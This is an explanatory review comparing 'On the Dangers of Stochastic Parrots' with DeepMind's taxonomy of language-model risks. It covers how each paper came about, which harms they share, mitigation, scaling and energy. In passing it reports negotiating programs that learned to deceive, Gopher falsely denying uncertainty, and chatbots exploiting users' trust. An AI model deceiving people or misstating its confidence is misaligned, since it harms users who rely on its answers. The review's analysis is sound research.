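# Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy of language-model harms compared with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

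## What are the two papers, and who wrote them?

In 2021 two groups of researchers published surveys of the harms that large language models might cause. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (Stochastic Parrots for short), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, came out in March. It grew out of a collaboration between linguists at the University of Washington and a research team at Google, and a quarrel with Google made it famous months before it appeared. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (the DeepMind report for short), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, came out in December and sorted 21 risks into six areas. Its 23 authors were all at DeepMind, a British AI laboratory that belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

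### Language models and their size

A language model learns from a body of text to predict missing or next pieces of text. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word that might follow. To produce text, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer string. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, is the shorter conference version of the DeepMind report. In its notation, the model represents a probability distribution p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) over sequences of words or characters, and generated language is a sample from that distribution.

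The idea was old by 2021. Bender and colleagues trace it to Claude Shannon's work of 1949, and engineers had used language models since the early 1980s as components of speech recognisers and translation systems. Scale was what had changed. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In one earlier family of neural networks, extra parameters brought no noticeable improvement. With the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, scores on standard tests kept rising as developers added parameters and text. So they kept adding them, as a few rows from the list of models in Stochastic Parrots show:

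| Year | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | Google | 340 million | 16 GB |
| 2020 | T-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| 2021 | Switch-C | Google | 1.6 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to Switch-C, the parameter count grew about 4,600-fold and the training text about 47-fold. Larger models could do a new task after seeing a few examples or none, so one model could serve many purposes. But the training text had become too large for anyone to check. Emily Bender said in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) that "the people building the things can't actually get their arms around the data".

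### An argument and a catalogue

Stochastic Parrots is a critical argument with no new experiments. It is written for people who build language technology, and its closing appeal is addressed to researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Bender told UW News, in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021), that the authors surveyed literature from a broad range of fields and pulled it together. They use that literature to challenge what they saw as a widespread assumption that progress in natural language processing depends on ever larger models. They ask researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs before starting a project, to collect only as much text as they can document, and to work on methods that need less data.

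In the DeepMind report, Weidinger and colleagues catalogue the risks of language models. They aim to support responsible decisions by organisations that work on these models, to contribute to public discussion, and to guide research groups trying to reduce the risks. For each risk, they describe the harm, cite examples where they have them, and invent a short exchange between a person and a model to illustrate it. They label a risk "observed" if someone has already seen it in a language model, and "anticipated" if they judge it likely but don't yet have the evidence.

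Weidinger et al. expected a mixed readership. A reader's guide at the front offers a one-minute route (study the table of risks) and a ten-minute route, then separate advice for people who build language models, people who know nothing about them, and people interested in one kind of harm or in remedies. Stochastic Parrots has no comparable guide and assumes its readers know what a leaderboard is.

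"Responsible innovation" is the unifying idea of the DeepMind report. In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues explain that it means anticipating, reflecting on and evaluating a technology's benefits and risks while developing it, bringing in multiple perspectives and communities, and then acting on what is learned. The report covers only part of this process. It leaves out the benefits of language models, and Weidinger and colleagues say they do not attempt a full ethical evaluation, which would require weighing benefits against risks. It concentrates on the risks of operating a model (running it to answer requests) and mentions the costs of training only briefly. It also leaves out systems that combine language with vision or robotics, and dangers that depend on capabilities several years away. The report does not judge whether anyone should build these systems, though Stochastic Parrots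 comes much closer to doing so.

The 2022 version also describes its method in more detail. DeepMind researchers from different disciplines first held "horizon-scanning" workshops to list risks that had already appeared and try to foresee others. They then searched the literature to add depth to the list and look for gaps, reading work in philosophy, political science, gender studies and computer science as well as policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. This is a reasonable way to get breadth, but less clearly a way to involve the communities mentioned in the definition of responsible innovation, because the workshops were internal. The 2021 report acknowledges something similar when it describes work with external partners and communities as something to deepen in future.

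### How Stochastic Parrots reached print

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with a private message on Twitter. On 8 September 2020, according to the timeline in Bender's talk *When the media comes calling* (2022), Timnit Gebru asked her whether she knew of any papers on the risks of large language models. Bender knew of none and proposed that they write one. Gebru led the Ethical AI team at Google with Margaret Mitchell, and Bender was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student in linguistics at the same university, joined two days later. On 15 September Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from their team, Ben Hutchinson, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Mark Díaz. The seven submitted the paper to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) on 7 October.

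According to the same timeline, Google told the authors who were its employees on 18 November to remove their names or retract the paper, but what happened next is disputed.

Google's account comes mainly from Jeff Dean, then its head of research, whose email to staff appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that it ignored recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru responded that she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her the identity of everyone he and another executive, Megan Kacholia, had consulted.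 Dean wrote that Google accepted her decision to resign.

In an email to colleagues, which Platformer also printed, Gebru said that she had warned the company's public relations and policy staff before the writing began and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. She said a senior manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November. She could hear the objections only from her own manager, who had a confidential document to read to her. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a reconstruction for Wired, adds that Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. On 1 December she offered to take her name off it if Google would explain who had reviewed it and how, and would set up a more transparent process for later research. Otherwise, she would leave after taking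 time to settle her team. Kacholia replied the next day that Gebru's employment should end sooner, citing her email to colleagues as conduct unfit for a manager, and Gebru announced that Google had fired her.

The accounts differ more over what to call the events than over what happened. In both, Gebru set conditions and said she would leave if Google refused them. But she had proposed to leave later, and Google ended her employment at once, citing her conduct as part of the reason. That looks more like a dismissal than Dean's wording allows. Dean's complaint that the paper was missing references persuaded few outsiders. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, remarked in MIT Technology Review that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft the magazine saw had 128 references and mentioned work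 on shrinking models and measuring bias, though it described these efforts as insufficient. The published version has 158 references. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper on 17 December. Simonite could not establish who at Google had decided to block it, or exactly why.

Mitchell's departure had a different immediate cause. Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company's statement, in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), cited several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination. Simonite's sources inside Google describe a narrower search, in which an automated script retrieved notes from her own work email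 about incidents she considered discriminatory. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. In a tweet quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), Mitchell wrote that firing Gebru had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". Google did not publish the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's exit, though Dean later told staff he was sorry the company had not handled the matter more sensitively.

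The final version of the paper, which went to the conference on 24 January 2021, lists four authors. Gebru's affiliation is Black in AI, a group she had co-founded. Mitchell, whom Google had suspended but not yet fired, signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", possibly a nod to the title of Gebru's six-page reply, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and Díaz are not listed. According to an acknowledgment, the paper is the work of seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names because their employer demanded it. The acknowledgment does not name them or the employer, but Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021), list the three as collaborators, and her timeline shows that they worked for Google.

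### How the DeepMind report reached print

DeepMind's researchers started their report in autumn 2020, while the other group was drafting and submitting Stochastic Parrots. They finished it in summer 2021, a few months after that paper came out, and posted it on 8 December alongside Gopher, DeepMind's own large language model. Given these dates, the report was probably not simply a reply to Stochastic Parrots, though the researchers cite it as one of several earlier papers outlining risks that they meant to build on.

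The 2022 version appeared in June at FAccT, the conference that had published Stochastic Parrots. FAccT's organisers had dropped Google as a sponsor after Gebru's exit. The paper has the same 23 authors in a different order and still lists 21 risks in six areas, with some of the headings reworded. It is 16 pages long, far shorter than the report. Weidinger and colleagues now label evidence and possible remedies separately for observed risks, and they cover anticipated risks in separate, shorter sections.

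### Academia and industry

Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, employed most of the people who wrote the two papers, so the papers don't fit well into a story of a university critique followed by an industry response. Five of the seven people who wrote Stochastic Parrots worked for Google when they submitted it, and two of the five ran its Ethical AI team. Three of the DeepMind report's authors also had university affiliations: Myra Cheng at the California Institute of Technology, Atoosa Kasirzadeh at the University of Toronto and Abeba Birhane at University College Dublin.

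The two groups also knew each other's work. Bender and colleagues thank Iason Gabriel and William Isaac, later authors of the DeepMind report, for comments on their drafts, and they twice quote a line from a paper Birhane co-wrote about AI training data. They also thank Samy Bengio, the Google manager who had to read the company's objections aloud to Gebru.

The contrast does hold for what an employer could forbid. Google could order its staff to take their names off "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", but it had no such power over Bender and McMillan-Major. Bender gave MIT Technology Review a copy of the draft in December 2020. She asked the magazine to withhold her co-authors' names for fear of repercussions, and said her position as a tenured professor underscored "the value of academic freedom".

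## Which harms do both papers name, and which appear in only one?

Fourteen of the 21 risks in the DeepMind report have at least a partial counterpart in Stochastic Parrots. The table groups the risks by the report's six areas and places each risk beside the nearest passage in sections 3 to 6 of Stochastic Parrots. "Shared" means that the same harm appears in both papers. "Partly shared" means that Stochastic Parrots mentions the harm through a single case or a different line of reasoning. Several of these labels are judgement calls.

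| Risk in the DeepMind report | Label | Nearest passage in the earlier paper (section) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity* | | | |
| Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Stereotypes in training data, output and classifiers (4.3, 6.2) | Shared |
| Exclusionary norms | Observed | "Value-lock"; the "women doctors" example (4.2, 6.2) | Shared |
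| Toxic language | Observed | Overtly abusive output (4.3, 6.2) | Shared |
| Lower performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Languages and dialects that developers neglect (3) | Shared |
| *II. Information hazards* | | | |
| Leaking private information | Observed | Extraction of personal data (6.2) | Shared |
| Inferring private information | Anticipated | None | Absent |
| Leaking or inferring other sensitive information | Anticipated | "Dangerous knowledge" as a clue to the training data (6.2) | Partly shared |
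| *III. Misinformation harms* | | | |
| False or misleading information | Observed | Fluent mistranslation (6.2) | Partly shared |
| Material harm from false or poor information | Observed | An arrest after a mistranslation (6.2) | Partly shared |
| Leading users to unethical or illegal acts | Observed | Readers who absorb stereotypes and then discriminate (6.2) | Partly shared |
| *IV. Malicious uses* | | | |
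| Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Text for extremist recruitment (6.2) | Shared |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Automated term papers (6.2) | Partly shared |
| Code for cyberattacks or weapons | Anticipated | None | Absent |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | None | Absent |
| *V. Human-computer interaction harms* | | | |
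| Over-reliance on systems that seem human | Anticipated | Readers who see intent in machine text (6.1) | Partly shared |
| Exploiting users' trust, nudging and manipulation | Anticipated | None | Absent |
| Stereotypes in an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Observed | None | Absent |
| *VI. Automation, access and environmental harms* | | | |
| Environmental harm from operating models | Observed | Energy costs of training and operation (3) | Shared |
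| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | None | Absent |
| Damage to creative economies | Anticipated | None | Absent |
| Unequal access to benefits | Observed | Who can afford and use a voice assistant (3) | Shared |

The report lists eleven observed risks and ten anticipated ones, and its overlap with the earlier paper is mostly among the observed risks. Seven of the eight shared risks are observed, while six of the seven with no counterpart in the earlier paper are anticipated.

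### Harms in both papers

Weidinger and colleagues cite Stochastic Parrots eleven times in their running text. Three of the citations are in the introductory pages, and five of the other eight concern a single risk, exclusionary norms. A norm is exclusionary when ordinary wording leaves some people out. For example, defining a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children implies that other families don't exist. Weidinger and colleagues take a subtler example from Bender and colleagues, who describe text that refers to women doctors "as if doctor itself entails not-woman". The 2022 version keeps this quotation.

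Weidinger et al. also suggest how a language model could exaggerate a slight imbalance in its training text. Some models always pick the most probable next word. If "he" is slightly more likely than "she" or "they" after a mention of a doctor, such a model will write "he" every time. But they note in an appendix that this method often performs poorly and that a little randomness gives better results, so it can explain only part of the problem.

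Value lock-in is the other idea that Weidinger and colleagues credit to Bender and colleagues. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses Black Lives Matter as its main example. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they also wrote up older cases. A model trained on the earlier text would miss this added coverage, and movements that the press ignored might not appear in the training data at all. Weidinger and colleagues add other examples, such as the singular "they" and the reclaimed slur "queer". They also extend the idea from values to facts, since a model can also lock in what people knew at one moment.

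Both papers cite existing research on stereotypes and abuse. Bender and colleagues cite a finding that BERT associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases when completing an analogy. Both papers cite the same experiments to show that models can produce toxic text from harmless prompts. Both also warn that filtering text can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Bender and colleagues describe a training set that excluded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex, which also removed a good deal of writing by LGBTQ people. Weidinger and colleagues point to toxicity detectors that wrongly flag African American English.

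On leaked data, both papers rely on work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted personal details from a language model. The DeepMind report gives their estimate that at least 0.1% of the samples they drew from GPT-2 were word-for-word copies of training text, some containing personal information. It also cites Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers. Bender and colleagues point out that even if the details were already public, collecting them in a model gives people another way to find them.

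Both papers also cite a study by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who showed that GPT-3 could imitate extremists. Bender and colleagues imagine recruiters filling message boards with generated extremist text, so that a newcomer feels surrounded by like-minded people. Weidinger and colleagues use the study as evidence of polarisation, but the disinformation risk that worries them most is similar to the one Bender and colleagues describe. They fear that generated text could create the false appearance of a majority opinion, as in 2017, when automated submissions swamped a US government consultation on internet regulation.

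The papers overlap less on false information. Weidinger and colleagues treat it as its own area of harm and illustrate it with invented exchanges, including one in which a model blames a hangover for the symptoms of an aneurysm. Bender and colleagues have no general category for wrong answers. Their main example is a translation error that led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian man. Software had translated "good morning" in his Facebook post as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. They argue that fluency makes such errors worse because a reader who cannot understand the original gets no hint that something is wrong.

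Sorting harms into areas can also separate harms that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" connects. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives or flood-stricken Sudan to suffer the environmental effects of English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The DeepMind report puts neglected languages in its first area and environmental damage in its sixth. Readers can look up either one quickly, but they have to connect the two themselves to see the injustice.

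### Harms in only one paper

Bender and colleagues name three costs or risks that are not among Weidinger and colleagues' 21. One is documentation debt, which a group incurs when its dataset is undocumented and too large to document after the fact. Without documentation, nobody can trace a harm to its source or hold anyone accountable for it. Weidinger and colleagues recommend documentation as a remedy for bias but don't list the lack of it as a risk.

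Another harm that appears only in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is misdirected research. About 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited the paper that introduced BERT. Much of this work measured how well such models did on tests of language understanding, which Bender and colleagues think a model can pass without understanding anything. They argue that this effort drew researchers away from other work, such as developing methods that need only small, carefully chosen datasets and so could serve more languages.

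"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects to the cost of training leading models. If only rich institutions can afford it, other researchers cannot contribute and many languages miss out. Weidinger and colleagues describe the same barrier. They argue that because so few organisations can build and inspect these models, those organisations bear much of the responsibility for finding and reducing risks, though this still leaves everyone else excluded.

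The first harm that only the DeepMind report names is the inference of private traits, which can happen without a data leak. A model might guess someone's religion, income or sexual orientation from how they write, using patterns in other people's text, so deleting that person's data from the training set would not protect them. Wrong guesses can also do damage if an employer or a government acts on them.

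Weidinger and colleagues point out that a government could use language models for surveillance, finding dissent with the same technique social networks were already using to find hate speech. A developer needs only a few examples to build a classifier that picks out one kind of text. On malicious code, Weidinger and colleagues cite the developers of a GPT-3-based coding assistant, who thought such tools might lower the cost of malware that changes its own features to avoid detection.

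Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy has a separate area for harms from chatbots, though the evidence in it comes mostly from older systems. In one experiment, two programs that negotiated in ordinary language learned to deceive, although nobody had designed them to. In another, people disclosed more private information to a chatbot that seemed human than to one that seemed like a machine. The concern is that a company could use this trust to extract information from people or steer their behaviour.

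Weidinger and colleagues are more tentative about economic risks. They consider mass unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term. They worry more that new jobs will split into a few well-paid ones and many poorly paid ones checking a model's output, perhaps at a faster pace and with less freedom, as some warehouse workers have experienced when working alongside robots. They also fear that models could imitate the work of writers and musicians closely enough to replace it without infringing copyright, though they acknowledge that this might also do some good by making educational and creative material more widely available.

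These additions probably don't reflect a disagreement. Several appear in Bender's (2024) lecture slides, *Societal Impacts of Language Technology*, including a classifier that outs people through their use of language, a search for critics of a government, and virtual assistants that companies present as female. The slides sort harms by whether the people who bear them choose to use a technology, have to use it, or never use it.

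Outside Stochastic Parrots, Bender also covers the working conditions of annotators, the people who label training data: low or withheld pay, distressing material and little psychological support. Weidinger and colleagues mention these conditions only to exclude them, along with the ethics of hardware supply chains, because they limit their report to operating models. They also exclude risks from superintelligence, which Bender and her co-authors did not raise in 2021.

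### What causes the harms

Bender and colleagues trace most of the harms to undocumented web text and to the fluent prose that models produce from it. They argue that each step in producing and collecting this text increases the share of dominant views. Internet users are disproportionately young and from richer countries. GPT-2's training data came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users in a 2016 survey were men. Harassment drives some people off such sites, and filtering then removes more of what marginalised groups have written.

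Readers are used to language that comes from a person, so they look for an intention behind machine-made text and find one. But such text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it". Some of it will also end up in the training data of later models, along with any prejudices it repeats.

Weidinger and colleagues don't try to tell a single story and instead give each area its own mechanism:

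- Discrimination arises because a model accurately reflects natural speech, including the unjust speech in its training data.
- Information hazards arise because a model predicts private or dangerous information that the data contain or imply.
- Misinformation arises because a model can assign high probability to false statements.
- Malicious uses come from people who intend harm.
- Interaction harms come from the conversational form.
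- The economic and environmental harms come from widely used products that benefit some groups more than others.

The word "accurately" is open to challenge because it suggests that the model is a faithful copy and that the fault lies in how people speak. According to Bender and colleagues, the model copies a skewed sample, in which white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common than in the population. Weidinger and colleagues concede much of this in their detailed discussion, saying that training data over-represent some communities and that models can exaggerate small biases.

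Distinguishing several mechanisms of harm helps in choosing remedies. Better data would do little to stop someone from using a working model to write malware. Weidinger and colleagues suggest regulation and limits on access for that kind of misuse. They add that even a harm that begins in the data may be easier to address at a later stage.

### The same example in both papers

Both papers mention advice on avoiding taxes, but they identify different problems with it. Suppose someone asks a model how to pay less tax and the model describes a scheme. In Bender and colleagues' version, the user knows the text is synthetic and doesn't believe it. But the wording hints at what is in the training data, and the user can take a name or phrase from it to search better elsewhere. Bender and colleagues therefore discuss the case next to leaks of personal data, as another way for a determined user to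 get at the training text.

Weidinger and colleagues classify tax advice as an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information. The advice describes a real scheme that the user could follow as written. It may harm the user or help the user harm others, even if the model's designers meant no harm.

If the scheme is invented, it is not an information hazard, because it isn't true. It falls under the report's third area, misinformation harms, where Weidinger and colleagues warn that false legal advice can lead people to commit crimes or lose money unintentionally. The harm that Bender and colleagues describe changes little, because the user never trusted the answer and might still find a useful clue in it. Their analysis applies to a model that nobody should believe, while the DeepMind report's analysis becomes more important as answers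 become more reliable.

### The anticipated risks since 2021

The labels "observed" and "anticipated" do not always fit the evidence. Weidinger and colleagues marked the gendering of assistants as observed, although their evidence came from voice assistants and similar products, most of which did not yet run on language models. They marked disinformation as anticipated, although a student had already used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum, and few readers noticed that a model had written it. They marked unequal access to benefits as observed, but the only evidence in their appendix is Stochastic Parrots, which contains no experiments.

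In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues reclassified disinformation as an observed risk and unequal access as an anticipated one. Three of the four works they cited as evidence of disinformation were already in the 2021 report, so the change looks more like a correction than a response to events. They also merged some risks and split another. The abstract still gives a total of 21 risks, but only 20 have their own headings, ten observed and ten anticipated. Weidinger and colleagues expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time.

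Cyberattack is the clearest case so far. In 2021, the worry was that coding tools might write simple working programs with less and less human help. Evaluators now test whether models can carry out whole attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of capability, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. This evidence concerns what models can do and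 doesn't show how often criminals use them.

The evidence of harm to people who trust chatbots is harder to judge, because the most serious claims are still allegations. The findings in the DeepMind report were modest, showing that people put more trust in information from chatbots that seemed human. Since 2025, several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's suicide. The allegations recall an exchange that Weidinger and colleagues invented in 2021, in which an anxious user asks for help and the model claims to be a fully qualified therapist.

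## What does each paper say about building larger models?

Bender and colleagues want the field to stop depending on ever larger models, and their advice on data would in practice limit how much text anyone could train on. Weidinger and colleagues take large models as given and focus on making them less harmful. Neither paper proposes a maximum model size.

### Planning before building

In Stochastic Parrots, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", Bender and colleagues ask researchers to plan more carefully before they build anything, but don't set a maximum size. They say researchers should start by considering money and emissions, before they choose a project, and should judge models by the energy and computation they use as well as by their scores. They cite an estimate from machine translation that it costs about $150,000 in computing to gain 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure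 of translation quality, using an automated search for better model designs.

The rule for data is stricter. A team should budget for documentation and collect only as much text as that budget lets it document thoroughly. Under this rule, OpenAI could have used the 570 GB of text it trained GPT-3 on only if it had also paid to document it. Bender and colleagues also want teams to choose what goes into a dataset, instead of scraping everything and removing the worst afterwards. For communities with little presence online, they point to the movement to decolonise education, which turned to oral histories because colonial views dominate written sources.

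"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends two methods from outside language research. One is the pre-mortem, a business technique in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to find out why. This brings up risks and alternatives to the plan. The other is value sensitive design, a set of methods for identifying the people who will use a technology or be affected by it, learning what they value, and designing for it. A team might write scenarios about the product's effects or consult a panel of people with relevant experience. Bender and colleagues want this done early, because researchers already committed to an idea are less likely to change course when they see evidence of harm.

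Bender and colleagues ask researchers to consider whether the benefits of large models outweigh the risks, but they don't call for a ban. They also discuss a case that counts against their own position. Language models have improved speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people, who might lose out if the field "backs off from the path of ever larger LMs." They reply that the largest models are usually too slow for live captions, and that there may be other ways to improve speech recognition. If large models turn out to be essential, developers could keep them for this purpose and try to limit the harm from generated text, perhaps through watermarking or regulation.

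"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is strictest about systems that imitate people convincingly. It calls work on synthetic human behaviour a "bright line", but does not rule it out if researchers understand the effects well enough to prevent foreseeable harm.

### Seven kinds of mitigation

Weidinger and colleagues are more optimistic. They believe that there is a feasible way to reduce every risk on their list, although some of the methods still need research. They name seven kinds of mitigation:

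- public policy, such as regulation and guidelines
- participatory projects, for example to create better datasets
- technical research, for example to make models more robust
- research in ethics and language processing, for example to build better tests
- operational decisions, such as releasing a model to a limited group
- research management, such as moving effort to particular questions
- product design, such as the interface of a digital assistant

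Weidinger and colleagues set conditions on the use of models but don't suggest a decision to stop enlarging them, though research management could include one. They consider a model unsafe to deploy if its developer has not done enough about harmful language. In the 2022 version, they also ask who should decide when a model is "safe enough", and accept that for some high-stakes uses nobody may be able to give the necessary assurance.

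Weidinger et al. place much of the responsibility on developers, partly because few others can inspect the models. Research also turns into products quickly, which leaves outsiders little time to react, and the same organisation often does the research and builds the product. In 2022 they add that some risks are easier to deal with during early research and training than in a finished product. Bender et al. make a similar point about timing, but they want the discussion to start before anyone has decided to train the model.

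### Gopher and the retrieval model

DeepMind announced the risk report on the same day as *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a study of its own large language model, Gopher, and a paper on a design meant to train more efficiently (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021, *Language modelling at scale*). Gopher has 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3. According to *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind trained it in November and December 2020. Work on the risk report had only just begun then, so the report could inform what DeepMind did with Gopher but not the decision to train it.

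DeepMind trained a series of models, from 44 million parameters up to Gopher, to study the effect of size. Larger models did better at reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, but size made no significant difference to logical reasoning or common sense. Some failures persisted at every size, including repetition, stereotypes and confident false statements. In one published conversation, Gopher gave wrong answers about the winner of a tennis tournament and about Euler's identity, a famous equation, and then denied being unsure of them.

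The third paper introduced RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer). An ordinary language model has to store what it learns in its parameters. RETRO also searches a separate collection of text for passages similar to the one it is processing, and uses them to improve its predictions. Rae and colleagues reported that RETRO needed about a tenth as many parameters as ordinary models to perform equally well, and took less energy to train. Researchers can also compare its output with the retrieved passages to help trace where a statement came from.

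RETRO addresses part of the criticism in Stochastic Parrots by making the model smaller and its sources easier to trace, but the collection it searches is on the scale of the internet, far too large to document by hand. Bender and colleagues had already made a similar objection to compressed versions of BERT, which have fewer parameters but still depend on large amounts of data.

### Size and truth

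Both papers draw on an argument that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). A language is a system of signs, each of which pairs a form, such as a written word, with a meaning. Training text contains only forms, so a model can learn from it which forms tend to occur together, but not what they mean. More text doesn't help, because it also contains only forms.

Bender and colleagues argue that models did well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, as researchers showed by removing the cues. In their view, any meaning in a model's output comes from its readers.

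Weidinger and colleagues use the argument more narrowly, to explain why models make false statements. A model learns how likely a sentence is, and likely sentences can be false. Its training text contains novels, jokes and lies, but removing these would not be enough, because a model can recombine true sentences into false ones. After training on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". A true sentence can also look almost the same as its denial, and one study found that BERT did not reliably distinguish "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly". The truth of "Obama is president" depends on when someone says it, which the training text may not show. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that scaling up "will be insufficient for fully resolving" the problem. At the time they could also cite a study in which larger models gave more false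 answers.

By 2022, Weidinger and colleagues had become more favourable to larger models. They now put "increasing model size" first among the ways to reduce misinformation, and cite results, including Gopher's, in which larger models were on balance better at answering factual questions. But they still write that scaling up "will likely be insufficient for resolving" the problem. These statements are compatible because a mitigation only has to make a harm less likely.

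Weidinger and colleagues suggest in both versions of their taxonomy that a lower error rate may not mean less harm. People may rely heavily on a model that is right 99% of the time but check one that is right half the time, so the better model could do more damage when it is wrong.

Changes other than size could also make a model more truthful. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues thought developers might need new designs or extra components to filter out false statements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to be honest, among other things. If a newer model makes fewer false statements, the improvement may be partly due to this stage rather than to scale.

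Bender and Koller's claim is harder to test because it concerns understanding, and a system might give true answers without understanding anything. Whether its answers are right or wrong therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true.

### Energy for training

The best-known emissions figure in Stochastic Parrots turned out to be far too high. The paper cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The estimate was for training with neural architecture search, an automated method that tries many designs for a model and keeps the best.

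*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), published a month after Stochastic Parrots, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than Strubell and colleagues' estimate. Google had run the search on a small substitute task and enlarged only the winning design, while Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size trials throughout. That mistake alone made their energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the rest of the difference. Developers can also reuse the resulting design, so they don't need to repeat the search for every model.

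Most of the people who made this correction worked for Google, including Jeff Dean, who had criticised the draft of Stochastic Parrots for ignoring work on efficiency. They had a reason to want a low number, but they also had records of the actual search, which Strubell and colleagues lacked.

The same paper contains a figure that supports Bender and colleagues' concern. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed amount. They calculate energy use as follows:

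kilowatt-hours = hours × number of chips × watts per chip × data-centre overhead ÷ 1,000

OpenAI used 10,000 chips for 14.8 days. Each drew about 330 watts, and cooling and other overheads added 10%, for a total of roughly 1,290 megawatt-hours. At the American average of 0.429 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that is just over 550 tonnes of emissions.

Patterson and colleagues made the same calculation for four Google models:

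| Model | Parameters | Share active for each piece of text | Energy (MWh) | Net emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 100% | 232 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 100% | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 100% | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard-600B | 619 billion | 0.25% | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 0.1% | 179 | 59 |

Net emissions account for clean energy the company bought. Switch Transformer has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but caused about a ninth of the emissions, mainly because it uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of environmental impact. Bender and colleagues ask researchers to report energy use directly, which makes more sense than judging a model by its size.

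*Scaling Language Models* puts Gopher's training emissions at 380 tonnes, somewhat more than a passenger jet emits on a return flight between London and New York. Weidinger and colleagues repeat this figure and the training figure for GPT-3 in a footnote to the 2022 version. They had excluded training from their scope, but they had little evidence on anything else.

### Energy for operation

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues expected that running language models would eventually use more energy than training them. Their evidence is two company claims reported in Patterson and colleagues' paper: Nvidia put running models at 80–90% of machine-learning work, and Amazon Web Services put it at 90% of demand in the cloud. Both figures are shares of computing work rather than energy, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that robust data was lacking.

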